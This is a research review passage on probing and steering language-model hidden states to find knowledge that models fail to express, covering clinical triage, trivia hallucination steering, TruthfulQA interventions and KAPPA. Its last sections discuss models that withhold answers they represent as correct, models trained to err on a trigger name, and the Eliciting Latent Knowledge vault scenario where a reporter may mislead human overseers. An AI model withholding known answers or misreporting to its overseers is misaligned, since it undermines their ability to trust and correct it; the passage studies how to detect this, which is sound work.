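In *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?*, Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues (2026) used 60 other triage cases to compare probes on the patient's text with probes at the token where the multiple-choice answer forms. The probes used autoencoder features to tell whether a case was an emergency. In Qwen3-8B, AUROC was 0.999 on the patient's text but 0.525, close to random guessing, at the answer token. In Gemma 3 12B it fell from 0.993 to 0.836. In the smaller Gemma 3 4B it fell from 0.954 to 0.871, a drop that could be due to chance.

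Despite this result, some information about urgency probably did reach the answer token in Qwen3-8B, since the model gave an acceptable answer in 75% of cases. It could have arrived in the last five layers, which the probe did not cover, or in a form lost by the autoencoder, whose reconstructions had an error of about 34%.

The measured failures also depended on the answer format, even when the patient's text stayed the same. Gemma 3 4B triaged 55.0% of cases correctly when it had to choose a letter and 71.7% when it answered freely. Changing which letter went with which option raised its multiple-choice accuracy to 69.8%.

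### Trivia: no corrections in 42 settings

Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026), in *Detection Without Correction*, tried to correct models' wrong answers to trivia questions, which have thousands of possible answers instead of two. They gave 500 TriviaQA questions to seven models with 117 million to 7 billion parameters, and trained probes to predict whether each answer would be wrong. Fluent but false answers are often called hallucinations.

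To try to correct wrong answers, Roy and colleagues computed a "hallucination direction", the difference between the average hidden states for right and wrong answers. They added this vector just before the model began its answer, at the layer where the probe worked best, using six strengths from −3 to +3 standard deviations. They corrected no wrong answers in any of the 42 combinations of model and strength.

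The probes were much weaker than the triage probe. The table compares their AUROC with that of a simpler signal, the probability the model assigned to the words of its answer.

| Model | Right answers | Probe | Output confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 13.2% | 0.677 | 0.645 |
| Pythia-160M | 9.6% | 0.583 | 0.575 |
| Pythia-410M | 21.0% | 0.668 | 0.711 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 33.3% | 0.726 | 0.749 |
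| GPT-2 XL | 29.3% | 0.705 | 0.730 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 43.8% | 0.660 | 0.761 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 64.1% | 0.671 | 0.752 |

Output confidence detected errors better than the probe in the five largest models. For Pythia-6.9B, this report uses the gap of 0.101 from Roy and colleagues' table, although their text gives 0.157. Confidence has the advantage of using the finished answer. A probe can be used to predict errors before the model has written anything, but in Qwen2.5-7B its AUROC at that point was only 0.630.

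For most of these models, then, the output predicts errors at least as well as the probe does, so there is little sign of knowledge that the models fail to express.

The absence of any corrections is odd. The seven models made about 2,400 errors, and Roy and colleagues tried six steering strengths on each. They also report no corrections when they sampled the answers at random, although random sampling should correct a few errors even without steering. They don't report how many answers changed, and they ran no positive control. Strict scoring may have hidden some corrections, or the edit may have had almost no effect.

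### Why one direction cannot supply the answer

Even a perfectly executed version of this experiment would probably have corrected few answers, because a probe can predict an error without detecting the right answer. For example, it might detect only that the question is obscure.

The steering vector has the same limitation. Suppose researchers add a vector *v* with strength α to the final hidden state. Leaving aside the final scaling step, the score of each possible token *t* changes by

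$$\Delta z(t) = \alpha\, w_t \cdot v$$

where $w_t$ is that token's row in the output matrix. This change doesn't depend on the question. If *v* raises "Canberra" relative to "Sydney", it helps a model that thinks Sydney is the capital of Australia. It gives "Canberra" the same advantage when the question is which city has the famous opera house.

An edit in an earlier layer can do more, because later layers can respond to the same vector differently for each question. It might strengthen whatever facts the model has already recalled. But the vector contains no information about which answer is right, so that information has to come from the model. By contrast, the successful repair of the task lists used a different target for each trial, which was the task the probe had decoded.

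A fixed direction is less of a problem in triage, because every missed hazard needs the same correction. The difficulty there is applying that correction only to the messages that need it.

### An earlier success with a fixed direction

Fixed directions have worked, however, on questions that invite common misconceptions. In *Inference-Time Intervention*, Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) used TruthfulQA, a set of 817 such questions, including one about what scholars once believed about the shape of the Earth. They showed LLaMA-7B questions with true or false answers attached and trained a probe on each attention head to tell true answers from false ones. The best probe was right 83.3% of the time.

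The intervention then has three steps:

1. Choose the 48 heads whose probes were most accurate.
2. For each head, find the unit vector θ that points from its average output on false answers to its average output on true ones.
3. While the model writes, replace the head's output *z* at every token with

$$z' = z + \alpha \sigma \theta$$

where σ is the standard deviation of the head's outputs along θ, and α sets the strength.

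The score combined truthfulness with informativeness, because a model could be perfectly truthful by always replying "I have no comment". Alpaca, a version of LLaMA trained to follow instructions, improved from 32.5% to 65.1%. The choice of direction affected the score. LLaMA-7B scored 30.5% unmodified, 31.2% with a random direction, 34.8% with the probes' own weight vectors and 42.3% with the differences between averages.

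Li and colleagues interpret their results as evidence that models represent more true information than they include in their answers. They cite a 40-point gap between a probe's accuracy and the model's, but like the gap in triage, this one compares scores on different tasks. The probe classified supplied answers as true or false, which guessing would get right about half the time, while the model had to write its own answers.

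The gains were also much smaller when the model ranked supplied answers. With the intervention, Alpaca put a true answer first for 31.9% of the questions, up from 27.8%. Much of the improvement in written answers may therefore come from a general change in how the model replies. Many false answers in TruthfulQA repeat popular misconceptions, so a push towards caution or denial could correct them without supplying a separate fact for each question.

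Li and colleagues also tested the same directions on TriviaQA, where accuracy rose from 89.6% to 91.1%. This is compatible with Roy and colleagues' result, because Li and colleagues' model only had to prefer the right answer to one false alternative, while Roy and colleagues' models had to produce the answer.

Later tests gave mixed results. *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Behavior Steering Interventions in LLMs* (2024) found that the intervention further separated the likelihoods of truthful and hallucinated text. *Steering When Necessary* (2025) argued that using the same strength for every answer can worsen answers that were already right, and reported much better scores with a strength that adapts to each answer.

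Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *IDEEA*, repeated the intervention on six newer models. All figures are percentages, before and after.

| Model | Truthful | Informative | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 93.7 → 95.7 | 63.0 → 54.9 | 56.7 → 50.9 |
| Llama 3 8B | 89.1 → 94.9 | 79.2 → 72.4 | 68.9 → 68.1 |
| Mistral 7B | 81.8 → 86.8 | 96.0 → 94.2 | 77.7 → 81.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 84.3 → 88.4 | 86.3 → 86.8 | 70.6 → 75.2 |
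| Gemma 2 9B | 85.3 → 86.1 | 73.2 → 90.9 | 58.5 → 77.0 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 88.6 → 90.4 | 39.2 → 56.0 | 27.9 → 46.3 |

The combined score rose by an average of 16.2% relative to the unmodified models, but essentially all of this gain came from the two Gemma models. In the other four, the gains and losses cancelled out. Even in the Gemma models, the intervention mostly made answers more informative and hardly changed how often they were true, which is strange because the direction is supposed to bring out hidden truths.

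Wang and colleagues got larger gains, 34.2% on average, by computing several directions and choosing among them based on the model's current hidden state. The original method may therefore be weak partly because it uses one direction for every question.

### Unused information or a crude intervention

The corrections may have failed because the model never used the information that the probe reads, so changing it would not change the answer. Or the model may use the information, but the intervention was too crude to change it in the right way. Roy and colleagues say their experiments can't distinguish these explanations.

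*Decodability is Not Causality* supports the first explanation. It divided the features used by a truth probe into those the model also relied on and those only the probe used. Switching off the shared features changed up to 27% of the model's outputs, compared with 6% for the probe-only features and 1% for random ones. The triage probe did nearly as well at layer 0 as at layer 23, so it too may rely heavily on traces of the input that have little to do with the reply.

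In *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), a probe decoded the truth perfectly, but steering along its direction at four strengths produced no truthful answers in 1,000 trials where the model had answered untruthfully. The strongest steering vector was at most 8.6% as long as a typical hidden state, so the intervention may have been too weak.

The same goes for triage. The strongest vector in that study had a length of 10, which would be about 2% of the length of the hidden states in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, compared with 50% in the repair of the task lists. Basu and colleagues don't report the length of Qwen2.5-7B's hidden states, but the net gain from their best vector, at layer 23, rose from 0 at strength 1 to 10 at strength 5 and 15 at strength 10, the highest they tried.

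Weakness can't explain every failure, however. Liu (2026), in *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, studied medical exam questions that Llama-3.1-8B answered correctly in at least 60% of sampled attempts but sometimes got wrong after long written reasoning. The model could evidently answer these questions. A probe distinguished such errors from other errors with 71.6% accuracy, though always guessing the more common kind would score 66.7%.

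Liu tried 29 versions of steering with fixed directions on 1,273 questions, and none reliably improved accuracy. In the three versions whose full replies Liu examined, 38 to 56% of the answers changed, so the edits did affect the model's output. The same code also passed a positive control, in which it changed whether the model refused requests. Steering along one direction, the average difference between right and wrong answers, lowered accuracy by 12.1 points. Liu suggests that this direction overlaps with others the model needs for ordinary reasoning, so steering along it disturbs that reasoning.

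Liu got slightly better results by training a small nonlinear network to compute a different change for each hidden state. It corrected 140 wrong answers and made 104 right ones wrong, a net gain of 2.8 points. This is modest evidence that fixed directions are too crude, since the p-value of 0.025 doesn't account for the many other tests. Taking the most common of ten sampled answers, without changing the hidden states, raised accuracy by 7.4 points.

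## Correct answers that a model ranks first but does not give

When a model answers a trivia question, the evidence is in its weights, not in the prompt. The model fails to locate the evidence if it doesn't recall a fact it stored in training, and fails to use the evidence if it recalls the fact but doesn't give it as the answer. To test what a model has stored, researchers can show it candidate answers and check whether it distinguishes the right ones from the wrong ones.

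Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, define knowledge in this way. For a question *q*, they form every pair of a right answer *a* and a wrong answer *b*, and count how often a scoring function *S* prefers the right one:

$$K = \frac{1}{|\Omega|}\sum_{(a,b)\in\Omega} \mathbf{1}\{S(q,a) > S(q,b)\}$$

Here Ω is the set of pairs, and *K* is 1 if every right answer outranks every wrong one. An *external* score uses only the model's output probabilities, whereas an *internal* score can also use its hidden states. Gekhman and colleagues say that a model has hidden knowledge if an internal score gives a clearly higher *K* than every external one.

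### The score on one question

One question in the study is "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" The B58 is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine with the same name. The table shows three of the scores for Gemma-2-9B. The second score comes from asking the model whether a candidate answer is correct.

| Answer | Correct | Probability of writing it | Probability of calling it correct | Probe |
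|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | yes | ≈ 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW | no | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| BMW Group | no | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | no | ≈ 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| Stellantis | no | ≈ 0 | ≈ 0 | 0.002 |

Two right and four wrong answers make eight pairs of one right and one wrong answer, and *K* is the fraction of pairs in which the right answer ranks higher. Ranking the answers by the model's probability of writing them puts "Volvo" above three wrong answers and "Volvo Buses" above none, so *K* is 3/8. Ranking them by the model's own judgement puts "Volvo Buses" above three wrong answers and "Volvo" above two, so *K* is 5/8; the tie between "Volvo Buses" and "BMW Group" doesn't count. The probe ranks the right answer higher in all eight pairs, so its *K* is 1.

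But like AUROC, *K* measures only the order. All six of the probe's values are below 0.5, so if the probe were used as a yes/no test, it would reject "Volvo Buses" too. A rule that ranks answers higher when they contain a word from the question would also score 1 here, since both right answers contain "Volvo".

### The 40% gap

The full experiment had about 1,700 questions about spouses, authors, manufacturers and record labels. Each model sampled 1,000 answers to every question, and another language model graded them. If the reference answer from the database Wikidata was not among the samples, Gekhman and colleagues added it. Their internal score came from a linear probe on the model's hidden state after it read a question and a candidate answer. They trained the probe on 2,000 other questions, chosen so that the facts in them could not help with the test.

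The probe had a higher *K* than all three external scores for every model and every type of question. The relative gap averaged 57% for Gemma-2-9B, 48% for Mistral-7B and 14% for Llama-3-8B, or 40% overall. A rise in *K* from 0.50 to 0.70, for example, would be a gap of 40%. In a smaller test on Qwen3-32B, the gap was 12.5%.

Classifiers trained only on the text of the questions and answers did no better than chance (about 50%) at telling right answers from wrong ones, while a probe on the hidden states scored 64.0%. The probe therefore used information that the model had computed. The comparison with the external scores is less fair, because the probe was trained on labelled examples and the external scores were not. A classifier trained on the output scores, like the one Ravulapalli and Chadha propose, would be a stronger baseline.

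For 56% of the questions, none of the 1,000 samples was right. On about 16% of these questions, or 9% of all questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one when it was added to the samples. Judging by the number of answers the grader handled, the models gave over 200 different answers to the average question about a spouse. A random score would seldom put the right one first among that many, so luck can't explain the result.

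However, the added answers are clean names from Wikidata, while the other answers are the model's own samples, and a probe might score an answer higher just for its cleaner format. One could check this by adding a wrong name from Wikidata, such as another person's spouse, and counting how often the probe ranks it first.

The probe was also much less useful for choosing an answer than one would expect from the 40%. Choosing the sample the probe scored highest raised accuracy from 21.2% to 23.7%, averaged over the three models, compared with 22.3% for choosing the most probable sample. Even with the right answer added to every list, the probe's highest-scoring answer was correct on only 32.0% of the questions.

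### Recognising an answer and having it available

The probe reads a hidden state that the model computes after receiving "Volvo Buses" in its input. It therefore tests recognition and doesn't show that the answer was present in the run that produced "BMW".

A model may retrieve different facts when it recognizes an answer than when it produces one. The words "Volvo Buses" may bring up facts about that company, including the B58, while "B58" brings up mostly the BMW engine. The weights would then contain the link between the B58 and Volvo Buses, but the failing run would not have retrieved it. This would be a locating failure, as when a model can confirm a moth's name but would not have produced it.

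In every setting, *K* was higher when the model was asked to judge answers than when they were scored by its probability of writing them. So the models could express some of this knowledge in their judgments even though they did not produce it when writing answers.

Evidence for a use failure would have to come from the hidden state at the end of the question, before any candidate answer appears. If a probe on that state ranked "Volvo Buses" above "BMW", the correct answer would have been available when the model began to generate its response.

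### Truth or recall

Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, argue that hidden states mainly reflect whether a model is recalling something, not whether what it recalls is true. A model might write that Barack Obama was born in Chicago because it strongly associates him with that city, and it would produce this answer in much the same way as a correct one. For an obscure person, the model may guess a plausible city because it has nothing to recall.

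They sorted 12,293 answers from Llama-3-8B. For each wrong answer, they blocked attention to the tokens of the person or thing in question and measured how far the output probabilities shifted. If the shift exceeded the average for correct answers, they called the error *associated*, and otherwise *unassociated*. This gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated ones. They then trained detectors to separate the correct answers from each kind of error, with these AUROC scores:

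| Detector | Associated errors | Unassociated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the last token | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Wikipedia page views of the subject | 0.48 | 0.87 |

Page views detect unassociated errors almost as well as the probe does, without any access to the model. Much of what looks like a model's awareness of its own errors may therefore reflect how well known the subject is.

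The 0.69 is harder to interpret. It is above chance, which could reflect a weak signal of truth or only the strength of recall. Every associated error had a shift above the threshold, while many correct answers must have been below it, since the threshold was the average shift of correct answers. A probe that detected only the strength of recall could use this difference. Matching each error to a correct answer with the same shift would remove the difference.

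An intervention study supports the link with recall. In *SCIURus*, Teplica, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a probe to predict how often a model would answer a question correctly, then ablated and patched components in eight models. The same interventions mostly changed both the model's accuracy and the probe's confidence. One exception was the question "What is the owner of Google Street View?" Restoring the hidden state at the word "Google" made the correct answer, "Google", less likely but raised the probe's confidence.

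This criticism applies less directly to Gekhman and colleagues, because they compare answers to the same question, which keeps the subject's fame constant. Their probe could still give the highest score to whichever answer is most strongly associated with the subject. A stricter test would limit the wrong answers to ones strongly associated with the subject, such as "Chicago" for Obama.

### Searching for truth without labels

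A probe that learns from labels learns whatever predicts those labels. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to avoid this by using no labels. They turned each question into two statements, one with the answer "yes" and one with "no", and searched for a direction in the hidden states that behaves as truth should. If $p^+$ and $p^-$ are the probe's probabilities that the two statements are true, the probe minimises

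$$\left(p^+ - (1 - p^-)\right)^2 + \min(p^+, p^-)^2$$

The first term penalises probabilities that don't add up to one, and the second discourages the probe from giving both statements a probability near 0.5. A probe that outputs 0.9 and 0.2 has a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while one that always outputs 0.5 has a loss of 0.25. Before training, Burns and colleagues subtract the average hidden state of all the "yes" statements from each of them, and do the same for "no", so that the probe can't succeed just by detecting the last word. The method beat the models' own answers by about 4% on average.

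Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, objected that properties other than truth also meet these conditions. For example, "most people believe this" would meet them nearly as well, because people who accept a statement usually reject its opposite. They also found that probes trained with labels often failed on negated statements. A probe that has learned truth should accept "Paris is not in Japan" as readily as "Paris is in France".

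Later work partly answered the second objection. Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, found two directions, one that separates true from false statements in general and another whose sign flips when a statement is negated. A probe trained only on affirmative statements mixes the two, which explains why it fails on negations. Training on both kinds of statement largely fixes this. *Prompt-Guided Internal States for Hallucination Detection of Large Language Models* (2024) attributes poor transfer between topics to truth being mixed with details of each topic, and asks the model directly whether a statement is true to make the signal more consistent.

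The first objection has held up better. In *Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) added the opinion of a character called Alice to the prompts. The unsupervised probes then often detected Alice's opinion instead of the right answer.

### Causal questions that defy common sense

*Causal Tongue-Tie* (Ding and Zhang, 2026), a study of causal reasoning, reports the largest gap between a probe and a model's answers. Its prompts contradict common sense, for example by describing a world in which smoking prevents lung cancer. On 80 such yes-or-no questions, nine models answered 35.0 to 52.5% correctly, while a linear probe scored 96.9 to 100%. Ding and Zhang conclude that the models encode the right answer but fail to say it.

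The two scores seem to measure different things. The probe was trained to tell the direction of 80 questions of the form "does *c* cause *e*?" and the same 80 reversed to "does *e* cause *c*?". Its test scores fit this too, since accuracies of 0.969 and 0.994 are impossible with 80 items but correspond to 155 and 159 out of 160, the number of forward and reversed questions together. The models' accuracy is measured on the yes/no answers to the 80 original questions, and only 47.5% of those answers are "yes", so knowing that a question runs forward doesn't determine its answer.

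The probe could plausibly have reached its score from the wording alone, since the order of the two nouns might reveal the direction, for instance if it matches their order in the story. In Qwen2.5-7B, a probe could read the direction with 98.8% accuracy by layer 4 of 28, which suggests something simpler than causal reasoning. Ding and Zhang report no classifier trained on the text alone. Their control task gave each cause and effect a random label that the forward and reversed questions shared, so a probe that detected only the order of the nouns would have failed the control task but done well on the real one.

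They acknowledge that the label is partly confounded with the format of the question. They also found that a probe trained on one phrasing averaged only 67.2% on four others, with some results at chance. For stronger evidence, they point to six sets of prompts with controlled wording, in which some prompts contain the same observations and differ only in what an intervention did. In Qwen2.5-14B, the probe and the model were both right on all of these, so there is no gap between them to explain in the cases where wording could help the probe least.

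Changing the answer format had a large effect. When Qwen2.5-7B had to choose between "*c* → *e*" and "*e* → *c*", its accuracy was close to 100%. The correct option was always A, so a preference for that letter could also explain the score. The model chose A only 37.5% of the time when A meant "yes" and B meant "no", so it had no general preference for A. Swapping the letters would show whether it preferred A in this format.

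Ding and Zhang took 42 questions that Qwen2.5-7B got wrong and replaced the last layer's hidden state at the last token with one from a different question that the model had answered correctly. This corrected 24 answers, while states from random questions corrected 13. Patching the last layer mostly copies over a finished answer, in this case the answer to another question.

### Aligning what the probe reads with what the model chooses

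Park, Pyun and Jo (2025), in *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions*, intervene with information from the failing run itself. They train two probes on the same hidden state. The *knowledge probe* predicts the correct option and the *prediction probe* predicts the option that the model will choose. The weight vectors of each probe span a small subspace of the hidden state. If *k* and *p* are the two probes' scores for the options, and the columns of *W* are the prediction probe's weight vectors, their method, KAPPA, changes the hidden state to

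$$h' = h + W(W^\top W)^{-1}(k - p)$$

This is the smallest change that makes the prediction probe's scores equal the knowledge probe's. If the knowledge probe scores two options 2 and −1 and the prediction probe scores them 0 and 1, the change makes the prediction probe's scores 2 and −1. In their experiments, however, Park and colleagues multiplied *k* by 10 or 30, which pushes the model much harder towards the knowledge probe's choice.

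The results for interventions on six layers were:

| Model and benchmark | Model alone | Knowledge probe | With KAPPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, TruthfulQA | 56.7% | 76.3% | 73.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, TruthfulQA | 58.8% | 80.1% | 64.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, age bias | 59.9% | 89.1% | 76.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, grade-school maths | 32.6% | 36.6% | 36.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, science and maths knowledge | 54.7% | 54.9% | 54.2% |
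| Qwen3-14B, grade-school maths | 63.5% | 56.6% | 60.8% |

The gains are large where the probe does much better than the model. In the last row, where the probe does worse than the model, KAPPA lowers accuracy, and the version that changes only one layer lowers it to 53.0%. One would expect this from a method that makes the model give the probe's answer, whether or not that answer is right. However, the later layers respond to the change, as they did in the repair of the task lists. Most attempts to steer along a fixed truth direction have achieved less than this.

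The probe's answers may not reflect what the model knew, because Park and colleagues trained the probe on each benchmark's answer key. The correct answer is "undetermined" for about half of the questions in the bias benchmark. Llama chose this option in 13 to 27% of cases and the probe in 38 to 51%, so the probe may have learned mainly that this option is often correct. True answers in TruthfulQA may also have a recognisable style, such as more cautious wording, which the probe could have learned to detect. On the benchmarks that test factual knowledge most directly, the probe had almost no advantage over the model's own answers.

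Adding a fixed steering vector raised Llama's accuracy on TruthfulQA to 62.3%, compared with 73.5% for KAPPA. Park and colleagues used random subspaces only as a baseline for measuring the angle between the two probes' subspaces. This angle was larger on benchmarks where the knowledge probe and the model disagreed more often, with a rank correlation of 0.976 for Llama and a non-significant 0.619 for Qwen. They take this as a geometric explanation of the gap, but much of the correlation may follow from the method. On a benchmark that the model mostly answers correctly, the two probes train on nearly the same labels and should end up with similar weights.

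KAPPA had little effect when the models wrote their answers freely. Qwen2.5-7B's score rose from 41.7% to 44.2% on TruthfulQA and fell from 91.6% to 90.7% on the maths problems. Without any intervention, the model solved only 47.8% of those maths problems as multiple-choice questions. Most of the gap between 47.8% and 91.6% came from writing out a solution, since the knowledge probe, which reads the hidden state, scored only slightly higher than the model's multiple-choice answers, at 50.3%.

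### Failing to express an answer and withholding it

A model that fails to express an answer represents the right one internally, but something else determines its output, such as a tendency to prefer familiar claims. A model that *withholds* an answer gives a wrong one because it has identified the right one and avoids it. Both can show the same probe result and the same error, but in the withholding model the right answer affects the output.

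Accuracy below chance can be a sign of withholding. Random guessing among four options is right 25% of the time, so a score near zero over many questions means that something steers the model away from the right option. A common misconception would have the same effect, so a low score alone doesn't show withholding. Asking the same questions in a setting that gives the model no reason to hide the answer helps distinguish the two. If the model then answers correctly, it had stored the facts.

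An intervention could separate the two cases more directly. Suppose the model represents option B as correct but answers C. Researchers could change the representation to mark C as correct, without changing anything else. A model that withholds the answer it represents as correct should then avoid C. A model that does not use the representation should still answer C, and one whose representation is too weak should, if anything, give C a higher probability.

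In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) trained models to make systematic mistakes whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt, so they knew what caused the errors. Probes in the middle layers usually still tracked the right answer. Probes can therefore recover an answer that a model has learned not to give, at least when the experimenters trained the behavior themselves and can check the truth.

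### Eliciting latent knowledge

The problem is harder when nobody can check the model's answer. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault and predicts what the security camera will show. A thief could steal the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the camera. The system might represent internally that the diamond is gone, while a person watching the video would believe it is still there.

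Suppose we train a *reporter*, such as a probe, to answer questions about the vault from the system's hidden states, using labels that people supply for situations they understand. Two different reporters would fit these labels perfectly. A *direct translator* reports what the system represents about the diamond. A *human simulator* works out what a person would believe after watching the video, and reports that. Both give the same answer on every training example that people label correctly, so we cannot tell them apart by their accuracy on those examples. They disagree in the case we care about, where the diamond has been stolen.

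Many of the probes covered so far used labels based on human judgement, such as the physicians' labels in triage. The probes that reported Alice's opinion show that removing the labels doesn't solve the problem, because a person's beliefs can be as consistent as the truth.

To tell the two reporters apart, researchers need cases in which people would be wrong but the experimenters know the truth. They can create such cases by showing the labellers only part of the evidence. In the vault, the labellers would see only the main camera, while the system also received data from a scale under the diamond. Researchers could then train a probe on the labels and test it on thefts that only the scale reveals. If the probe reports that the diamond is gone, it is not simulating the labellers, but if it reports that the diamond is there, it may be a human simulator, or the system may never have used the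 scale.

An intervention could help with that last ambiguity. Changing only the scale's reading should change a direct translator's report but not a human simulator's. If the system's own actions also change, for example if it locks the doors, then it represented the theft, and a probe that still reports the diamond as safe is reading something other than that representation.
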